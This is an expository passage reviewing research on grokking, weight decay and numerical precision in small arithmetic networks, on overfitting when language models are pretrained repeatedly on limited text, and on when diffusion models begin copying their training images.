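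Near the critical size, neither mechanism should have much of an advantage. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 of the 12,769 entries, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six had clearly generalised only partially by the end of training, including one with 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before they generalised fully.

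The account doesn't explain why grokking also occurs without weight decay, as it did in the original division run. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the implicit bias of gradient descent also favours the rule, but more weakly than weight decay does.

### An early preference and a late one

*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) proved that gradient descent can be biased towards one kind of solution early in training and another later. The proof is for networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L, where L is the number of layers in a simple network. Training starts from fixed weights scaled up by a large factor α, and uses infinitesimal steps and a small weight decay λ.

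When the weights are large, a tiny proportional change in them is enough to fit the data. The hidden units therefore go on computing nearly the same random features as at the start, and the network behaves like a linear model on those features. Meanwhile, weight decay shrinks the weights roughly as αe^(−λt), where t is the training time. This factor reaches 1 at

t = (ln α)/λ.

Around then, tiny changes are no longer enough, and the features have to change too. Lyu and colleagues proved that for any small fraction c, the network still behaves like the linear model at 1 − c times this moment. By 1 + c times this moment, it is close to a solution that meets the first-order conditions for the smallest weight norm or the largest margin. Halving λ or raising α from 100 to 10,000 doubles the delay.

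Their experiments showed the same dependence. They trained a two-layer ReLU network by full-batch gradient descent on 40% of the table for addition modulo 97. The network fitted its training entries within a million steps, but its test accuracy stayed near chance until about ten million steps and then jumped to 100%. Larger starting weights or weaker weight decay delayed the jump.

The delay also occurs outside modular arithmetic. Lyu and colleagues also used matrix factorisation to complete an ordinary multiplication table, which is a matrix of rank one, from 5% of its entries. The theory predicts that the early solution puts 0 in every hidden entry, as direct linear regression would. In the experiment, the training loss became small after about 10 steps, but the test loss dropped only after about a million.

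The later solution can also generalise worse. Lyu and colleagues trained a diagonal linear network on a linear classification task with a large ordinary margin. Its test accuracy first reached 100% and later fell to nearly 50%, which they call misgrokking. As in linear regression, a bias towards certain solutions helps only when it suits the task.

Without weight decay, the ReLU network eventually generalised, but extremely slowly. Test accuracy rose from about 0% to 100% as the total training time, measured as the sum of the step sizes, went from 10¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Reaching such long times required increasing the step size as the loss fell.

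### When rounding errors stop training

Networks trained on small datasets without weight decay often seem never to generalise. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) traced this to rounding errors in the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities by dividing each score's exponential by the sum of all the exponentials.

Suppose the network scores the correct answer 17 points higher than the only other possible answer. The exponential of the lower score is then e⁻¹⁷, or about 0.00000004, times the exponential of the higher one. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers hold only about seven significant digits, so adding this ratio to 1 gives exactly 1. The computed probability of the correct answer is then 1, the loss is 0, and the correct answer's score gets no gradient. Once this happens on most examples, the network can no longer learn the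 rule.

The leads grow this large because larger scores keep lowering the loss after the network has fitted every training example. Prieto and colleagues found that after this point the updates, especially in the last layers, pointed largely in the direction of the existing weights. Updates in that direction mostly just enlarge the scores.

They tested the explanation on an MLP that learned addition modulo 113 without regularisation. On training sets of intermediate size, test accuracy began to rise, then stopped when the rounding errors began. Calculating the softmax with 64-bit numbers delayed the errors, and using 16-bit numbers made them start sooner. This is the clearest evidence for their explanation, because only the precision changed.

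With 40% of the table, even 64-bit numbers were not enough. Prieto and colleagues therefore replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly, equal to x + 1 for positive scores and 1/(1 − x) for negative ones. The network then generalised without regularisation, although its weight norm increased substantially. Replacing the exponential changes the loss function, so it could also affect which solutions training favours.

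Another of their methods removes the part of each gradient that points along the current weights. With this change to plain gradient descent, a transformer learned subtraction modulo 113 within 400 steps, without weight decay or a long period of memorisation. The method adds no penalty, but it keeps the weight norm nearly constant when the steps are small so, like weight decay, it limits the growth of the weights.

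The delay also depends on how easily the network can memorise. When Prieto and colleagues represented each number by 14 random binary digits instead of giving it its own input, training and test accuracy rose together, again without regularisation.

### What weight decay is needed for

When a network trains on a small part of the table, with the usual softmax and 32-bit numbers, it needs something to stop its scores from growing until the gradients vanish. Weight decay does this, but so does removing the part of the gradient that enlarges the weights. The network can therefore learn the rule without an explicit penalty.

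Where rounding errors don't stop training, weight decay mainly shortens the delay between memorisation and generalisation, by an amount that ranges from modest to enormous. Without it, Power and colleagues' transformer learned division in about a million steps, while Lyu and colleagues' network would have needed more ordinary steps than anyone could run. The optimiser probably explains much of this difference. Power and colleagues used Adam, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so the weights keep changing even when the gradients become tiny.

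Ungrokking probably depends on weight decay. A network that has learned the rule already fits every remaining example, so without weight decay, training would be unlikely to make it memorise them instead.

### Local volume falls while test accuracy rises

Fan and colleagues measured the volume of the low-loss region around a network during grokking, using the same random directions as in their image experiments. They trained an MLP with one hidden layer on about a third of the table for arithmetic modulo 97. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, the training loss hardly changed, but test accuracy rose substantially. The volume fell steadily over the same period, even while test accuracy was still flat. Training sets with 30% and 31% of the table gave the same pattern, whereas longer training on MNIST barely changed the volume.

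The network therefore moved from a flatter solution that memorised to a sharper one that generalised. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that flatness causes the improvement. It also counts against the suggestion that training wanders at random until it enters a large region, since the volume shrank steadily. Fan and colleagues point out that a network can compute a simple rule without being flat.

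### Generalising networks have more total volume

In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) reached what seems to be the opposite conclusion. They trained a one-layer transformer on half the entries in a modulo-67 arithmetic table, and used a version of the Wang–Landau algorithm to estimate the volume of parameter space occupied by networks with each combination of training loss and test accuracy. For both x + y and x² + y, networks that generalised well occupied most of the volume at low training loss.

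Training with AdamW did not find these generalising networks at first. The loss fell quickly, but test accuracy stayed low and rose only later. Zhang and colleagues compare this to glass, which forms when a liquid cools too fast for its molecules to settle into an orderly arrangement. In their account, the optimiser lowers the loss so fast that the network ends up in an atypical, memorising state, which it takes a long time to leave because the gradients there are small.

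They found no dip in volume between the memorising and generalising networks, and conclude from this that grokking doesn't involve crossing a barrier, contrary to an earlier theory. But their estimate combines all networks with the same loss and accuracy, so it can't rule out a barrier around a particular memorising network.

A large total volume didn't lead to generalisation on every table. For x³ + xy² + y, which the transformer couldn't learn by ordinary training, typical low-loss networks also failed to generalise, though some reached about 20% test accuracy, compared with 1.5% for guessing.

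Zhang and colleagues also tested the role of the weight norm. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) had attributed grokking to a mismatch between how training loss and test loss depend on that norm. When Zhang and colleagues held the norm at 30, the delay largely disappeared, and AdamW's path stayed close to the typical test accuracy at each loss. However, their own optimiser, WanD, also generalised with little delay while the norm rose to about 175, so a small norm isn't necessary. WanD adapts the Wang–Landau algorithm to use only the training loss. It needed about 2,000 steps for addition, similar to AdamW.

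In a further test on x² + y, a combination of WanD and AdamW generalised nearly three times as fast as AdamW alone. The comparison isn't fair, because the mix of the two optimisers depended on the current test accuracy, which isn't available in ordinary training.

### How both volume results can be true

Fan and colleagues measured the region around one network at a time, while Zhang and colleagues added up the volume of all networks with the same loss and accuracy. Both results can be true if each generalising network has a smaller region around it but there are many more such networks. The two groups also used different architectures, moduli and shares of the table, and neither group measured what the other did.

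Zhang and colleagues' own explanation for the larger total volume fits less well with the local measurements. They suggest that the rule uses only a few of the network's units, leaving the other parameters free to vary. This should also make the region around each generalising network larger. Fan and colleagues' method could have missed that difference, because it measures along random directions, which largely miss a region's flattest ones. Measuring both kinds of volume on the same networks would help to test the explanation.

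Zhang and colleagues' result supports the volume hypothesis for the two learnable tables, at least when fitting the data means reaching a very low loss. But AdamW reached a memorising solution first, so a large total volume doesn't guarantee that an optimiser will find a good solution quickly.

The estimate may also include some of the effect of weight decay. Zhang and colleagues limited every parameter to a range chosen to cover the values that normal training reaches, and their normal training used strong weight decay. Within that range, few networks can reach a very low loss through a mechanism that needs large weights. The large volume of generalising networks and the efficiency that Varma and colleagues measured could therefore have the same cause. If so, typical low-loss networks should memorise when the training set is below the critical size. Zhang and colleagues did not test this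 prediction, because they estimated volumes only for training sets containing half of the table.

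## Language and diffusion models trained repeatedly on limited data

Large generative models, which produce text or images, tend to generalise first and then gradually overfit when they train for a long time on a limited dataset. A small network trained on modular arithmetic can instead overfit first and generalise much later.

Language models usually avoid overfitting because they are trained on most of their text only once. Given a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. The loss is the same as for classifiers, with the actual next token as the correct label, and is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. During a single pass, every batch contains text that is new to the model, so gradient steps go, on average, towards lower loss on new text.

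New text for training language models is running short. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computing power used for training grows about fourfold a year, while web text grows by only 3%. Developers who run out of new text can train larger models or reuse the same text, but both can cause overfitting.

Fitting text exactly is more harmful than fitting correct image labels, because the next word is partly random. Suppose two words are equally likely to follow a phrase. A model that gives each a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 on new text, while a model that memorised the word in its training text and gives it a probability of 0.999 has an average loss of 3.45. Memorising the word is like memorising a wrong label. The harm also depends on the measure used, because overconfidence raises the loss but doesn't lower a classifier's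 accuracy if the right class still scores highest.

Repeated training on very little text can make a model much worse at predicting new text. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) reports a run in which a model with 134 million parameters trained on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. Its loss on new text fell to 4.97 after about five passes, then rose to 7.80 by the 32nd. Over the same period, its perplexity rose from 144 to about 2,440. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, and it equals the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty.

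### Training on 200 million tokens

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss on new text could go with 200 million training tokens and unlimited computing power. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Under a common rule for using computing power efficiently, the largest model would be trained on 28 billion tokens, 140 times as many.

They began with the usual weight decay of 0.1 and tuned the step size and the number of passes. With too many passes, the training loss kept falling while the loss on new text rose. Making the model about ten times as large improved the loss by less than 0.1, and the largest model did worse than the one with 600 million parameters. They then tuned the weight decay too:

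| Parameters | Best passes with weight decay of 0.1 | Best weight decay | Best passes with that weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 8 | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 8 | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 4 | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 4 | 3.2 | 8 |

The best weight decay was up to 32 times the usual value, and it let every model benefit from twice as many passes. Larger models now did consistently better, with a loss of about

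3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Tuned ridge regression removes the peak in test error from linear regression in a similar way. Strong weight decay looked bad for most of a run, because the loss fell slowly at first and dropped quickly only near the end.

Kim and colleagues also trained several models separately and averaged the scores they gave to each token, a method called ensembling. Their estimates of the best possible losses were:

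| Method | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Usual weight decay, best model size | 3.75 | 42.5 |
| Tuned weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 | 30.9 |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 | 28.2 |
| The same, with settings tuned for the ensemble | 3.27 | 26.3 |
| Unlimited number and size of models | 3.17 | 23.8 |

They estimate that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to reach a loss of 3.17. All the figures so far except the first are extrapolations from at most five models per ensemble and four model sizes. Among the models actually trained, the 1.4-billion-parameter model with tuned weight decay did as well as the usual method would with 2.09 times as much text, and an ensemble of five such models did as well as it would with 3.75 times as much. A single 300-million-parameter model, trained partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight, kept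 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

### Why averaging helps

Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, explain the benefit of ensembles by splitting the error of a model into a shared part and a part that differs between models. For squared error, an ensemble of K models has an expected error of

C + (S − C)/K,

where S is the expected squared error of one model and C is the average product of two models' errors on the same input. If S is 1 and C is 0.6, four models together have an error of 0.7.

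They calculated how both parts change during training in a linear model with random features, at the double descent peak. Without label noise, S eventually grows as the square root of the training time, while C stays bounded. Averaging reduces S, so on some tasks a larger ensemble should train for longer. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that ensembles usually did best when each member had twice as many passes over the data and half as much weight decay as was best for a single model. Each member overfitted more, but their average was better.

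Yang, Miao and Bordelon also trained language models on 10 to 100 million tokens. Single models did best after roughly 9 to 14 passes through the data, and larger ones peaked sooner. Ensembling delayed the peak and reduced the later rise in loss. An ensemble of four models had a loss 0.16 nats lower than a single model of twice the width trained with the same compute.

### How much weight decay is enough?

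The best weight decay depends on how often the text repeats. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models for up to 16 passes and compared each loss with a prediction for the same amount of entirely new text. In their simplest formula, repetition adds

P × R × N/U

to the loss, where R is the number of passes after the first, N the number of parameters, U the number of distinct tokens and P a fitted constant. Doubling the model, doubling the extra passes or halving the text therefore doubles the penalty. More detailed versions fitted better and made the penalty grow even faster.

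Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1 reduced P by about 70%, but it increased the loss at every compute budget when every token was new. Even with repeated text, whether strong weight decay helped depended on the amount of text. It lowered perplexity from 23.1 to 20.3 with 250 million tokens, but raised it from 18.5 to 18.8 with 500 million tokens and the same compute. These comparisons used the fitted formula to choose each model's size and number of passes for its weight decay.

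Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, fitted a rule for choosing the weight decay. Doubling the number of passes over the text raises the best weight decay by about 58%, and doubling the amount of text lowers it by about 45%. Earlier scaling formulas predicted that, with fixed settings, extra computing power would eventually make the loss worse, but the loss kept improving with tuned settings and ensembles.

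Other changes to training can provide some of the benefit of weight decay. Kim and colleagues used batches of 64 sequences and repeated the text in the same order on every pass. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) reshuffled the sequences and tuned the batch size on 1 billion tokens. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, reducing the batch from 512 sequences to 64 lowered the loss from 3.124 to 2.977 and raised the best number of passes from 8 to 20. With the smaller batch, a weight decay of 0.3 was best both for one pass and for many.

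Very strong weight decay is therefore not always necessary when a model trains on repeated text. Min still found that tuning weight decay was important with large batches or scarcer text. Kim and colleagues' largest model had 7 parameters per token, compared with 1.5 for Min's, so it probably needed more regularisation.

Min attributes the advantage of small batches to gradient noise. Late in training, the large-batch model had lower training loss but higher loss on new text, so too little optimisation doesn't explain its worse performance. But noise is probably not the whole explanation. Batches of 16 sequences give noisier gradients than batches of 64, yet they led to more overfitting, perhaps because they also mean more updates. Min tried to give large batches the same benefit, including by adding noise to the gradients, but found no clear improvement.

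Varying the training text also helped. With the smaller batch size, Min got a loss of 3.011 when repeating batches in a fixed order and 2.977 when reshuffling the sequences. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) hid random tokens in an extra copy of each passage, a kind of data augmentation. This lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317 for a 1.4-billion-parameter model that already had strong weight decay.

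Xu and colleagues also corrected a comparison with diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. When trained repeatedly on 100 million tokens with a weight decay of 0.1, a diffusion model had a loss of 3.60, compared with 3.88 for an ordinary model of the same size. With strong weight decay, the loss was 3.48 for the diffusion model and 3.42 for the ordinary one. The diffusion losses are upper limits, so these results don't show that the diffusion model was worse, but most of its apparent advantage had come from weak regularisation of the ordinary model.

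### The exact minimum produces copies

Diffusion models for images generate a picture by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. To train one, developers mix noise into real images,

x = e^(−t) × image + √(1 − e^(−2t)) × noise,

and train a network to predict the noise from x. A larger t means more noise. Predicting the noise amounts to predicting the original image, and under squared error the best prediction is the average of all the images that could have produced x, weighted by their probability.

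With a finite training set, the only candidates are the training images a₁, a₂ and so on. At the exact minimum of the training loss, the network therefore predicts a weighted average of them, in which the weight of aᵢ is proportional to

exp(−‖x − e^(−t)aᵢ‖² / 2(1 − e^(−2t))).

When little noise is left, nearly all the weight goes to the closest training image, so the process ends with a copy of it.

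For example, suppose each image is a single number, the true images are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the training set contains only −1 and 1. If x is 0.2 and the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the best estimate of the original is about 0.2 (ignoring the factor e^(−t), which is close to 1). The exact minimiser instead predicts 1, which gets e⁴⁰ times as much weight as −1.

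Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, contrast diffusion models with classifiers, which can fit their training data and still generalise. A classifier's training loss does not directly constrain its outputs on other inputs, so solutions that fit the training data can generalise well or badly. In a diffusion model, the noise can turn a training image into any input, so the training loss determines the best prediction for every input. Every exact minimiser therefore computes the same function, which produces copies of the training images. Neither volume nor implicit bias can select a better function at the minimum, so a useful model must not reach it.

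### When copying begins

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured how long a diffusion model can train before it starts to copy its training images. They used SGD with momentum to train networks with 1 to 16 million parameters on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. At 40 points during each run, they generated 10,000 images. They counted an image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

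For the network with 4 million parameters, image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copying began later, after about 300 steps per training image, which is about 307,000 steps for 1,024 images and 9.8 million for 32,768. With 1,024 training images, none of the images the network generated at 190,000 steps were copies, but 47.2% were copies at 1.62 million steps. With fewer than about 330 training images, copying would start before quality stopped improving.

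Doubling the network's width halved both the time it took to learn to generate good images and the time before it began copying training images, and the smallest training set that allowed good images without copies stayed about the same. Bonnaire and colleagues also expect that a network trained on enough images for its size could not memorise them however long it trained, so early stopping would not be needed to prevent copying.

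Bonnaire and colleagues tested whether copying begins once the network has seen each image a fixed number of times. Their runs with batches of 512 images could not rule this out, because 300 steps per training image means about 154,000 views of each, regardless of the size of the training set. They therefore trained on the whole set, of 128 to 512 images, at every step. The number of steps before copying still grew in proportion to the number of images, so the network saw each image in a larger set more times before copying began.

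However, Marion and Wu varied the batch size from 16 to 128 on CIFAR-10 images and found that doubling it halved the number of steps before memorisation, as we would expect if the number of views did matter. Both results could be right if increasing the batch size speeds up memorisation only up to some size.

### Early stopping as a regulariser

Linear regression shows how stopping early can prevent overfitting. If gradient descent starts at zero and takes small steps, then after a training time t (the sum of the step sizes) it has fitted a share

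1 − exp(−γ²t)

of the labels' pattern along a direction with singular value γ. At t = 100, it has completely fitted a direction with γ = 1 but only 1% of one with γ = 0.01. In the earlier example, fitting a label error of 0.5 along the weaker direction made a weight wrong by 50. Stopping at t = 100 makes it wrong by only 0.5. Ridge regression with λ = 0.01 has almost the same effect in both directions.

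Bonnaire and colleagues used a similar calculation to explain the delay before copying. They analysed a network with a fixed, random first layer, so that training is linear in the remaining weights. Suppose there are d pixels and n images, with many more images than pixels and many more random features than images. Training then has about d fast directions, which capture the overall distribution of the images and are learned in a time that doesn't depend on n. Another n or so slow directions capture the peculiarities of individual images and are learned in a time proportional to n. The remaining directions affect neither the training loss nor the test loss. Classifiers trained on partly random labels similarly learn real patterns before noise.

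With 1,000 pixels and 100,000 images, memorisation would take about 100 times as long as learning the distribution, up to a constant factor. One explanation is that the loss is an average over all n images, so a detail found in only one of them contributes just 1/n of the gradient. The calculation uses no random batches, so the delay doesn't depend on the noise they would add. But the training images in it are pure random noise, so it can't explain why a real network learns to produce realistic faces.

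### Later results on copying

*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2025), which Marion and Wu cite as independent work, also found that the time before memorisation grows in proportion to the size of the training set. Marion and Wu's own experiments confirmed this with up to 16,384 images, and found that larger networks memorise sooner, testing sizes up to 201 million parameters. They think the question of why large diffusion models don't memorise is largely resolved, because training on a very large dataset ends long before memorisation would begin. That explains why most generated images are new, but Bonnaire and colleagues cite studies that recovered training images from Stable Diffusion and DALL·E, two widely used image generators.

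Early stopping also doesn't guarantee good images. In Marion and Wu's runs on CIFAR-10, the distance between generated and real images fell, rose and then fell again, whether the real images came from the training set or the test set. They could not explain the temporary rise and did not see it on ImageNet. Smaller batches and larger steps gave better images before memorisation began, so the optimiser's settings affect what a diffusion model learns as well as when it starts to copy.

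Large steps may also directly prevent copying. Marion and Wu describe earlier work showing that the minimum where the model copies its training data is usually sharp, so gradient descent with a large enough step size can't settle there. The same stability limit steers image classifiers towards flatter solutions.

Weight decay can also help diffusion models, depending on the amount of data. In *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025), wide networks with light weight decay copied heavily from their 3,200 training examples. A suitable amount of weight decay prevented the copying and improved generalisation. With more data, strong weight decay made the models worse, as it did for language models that saw their text only once.
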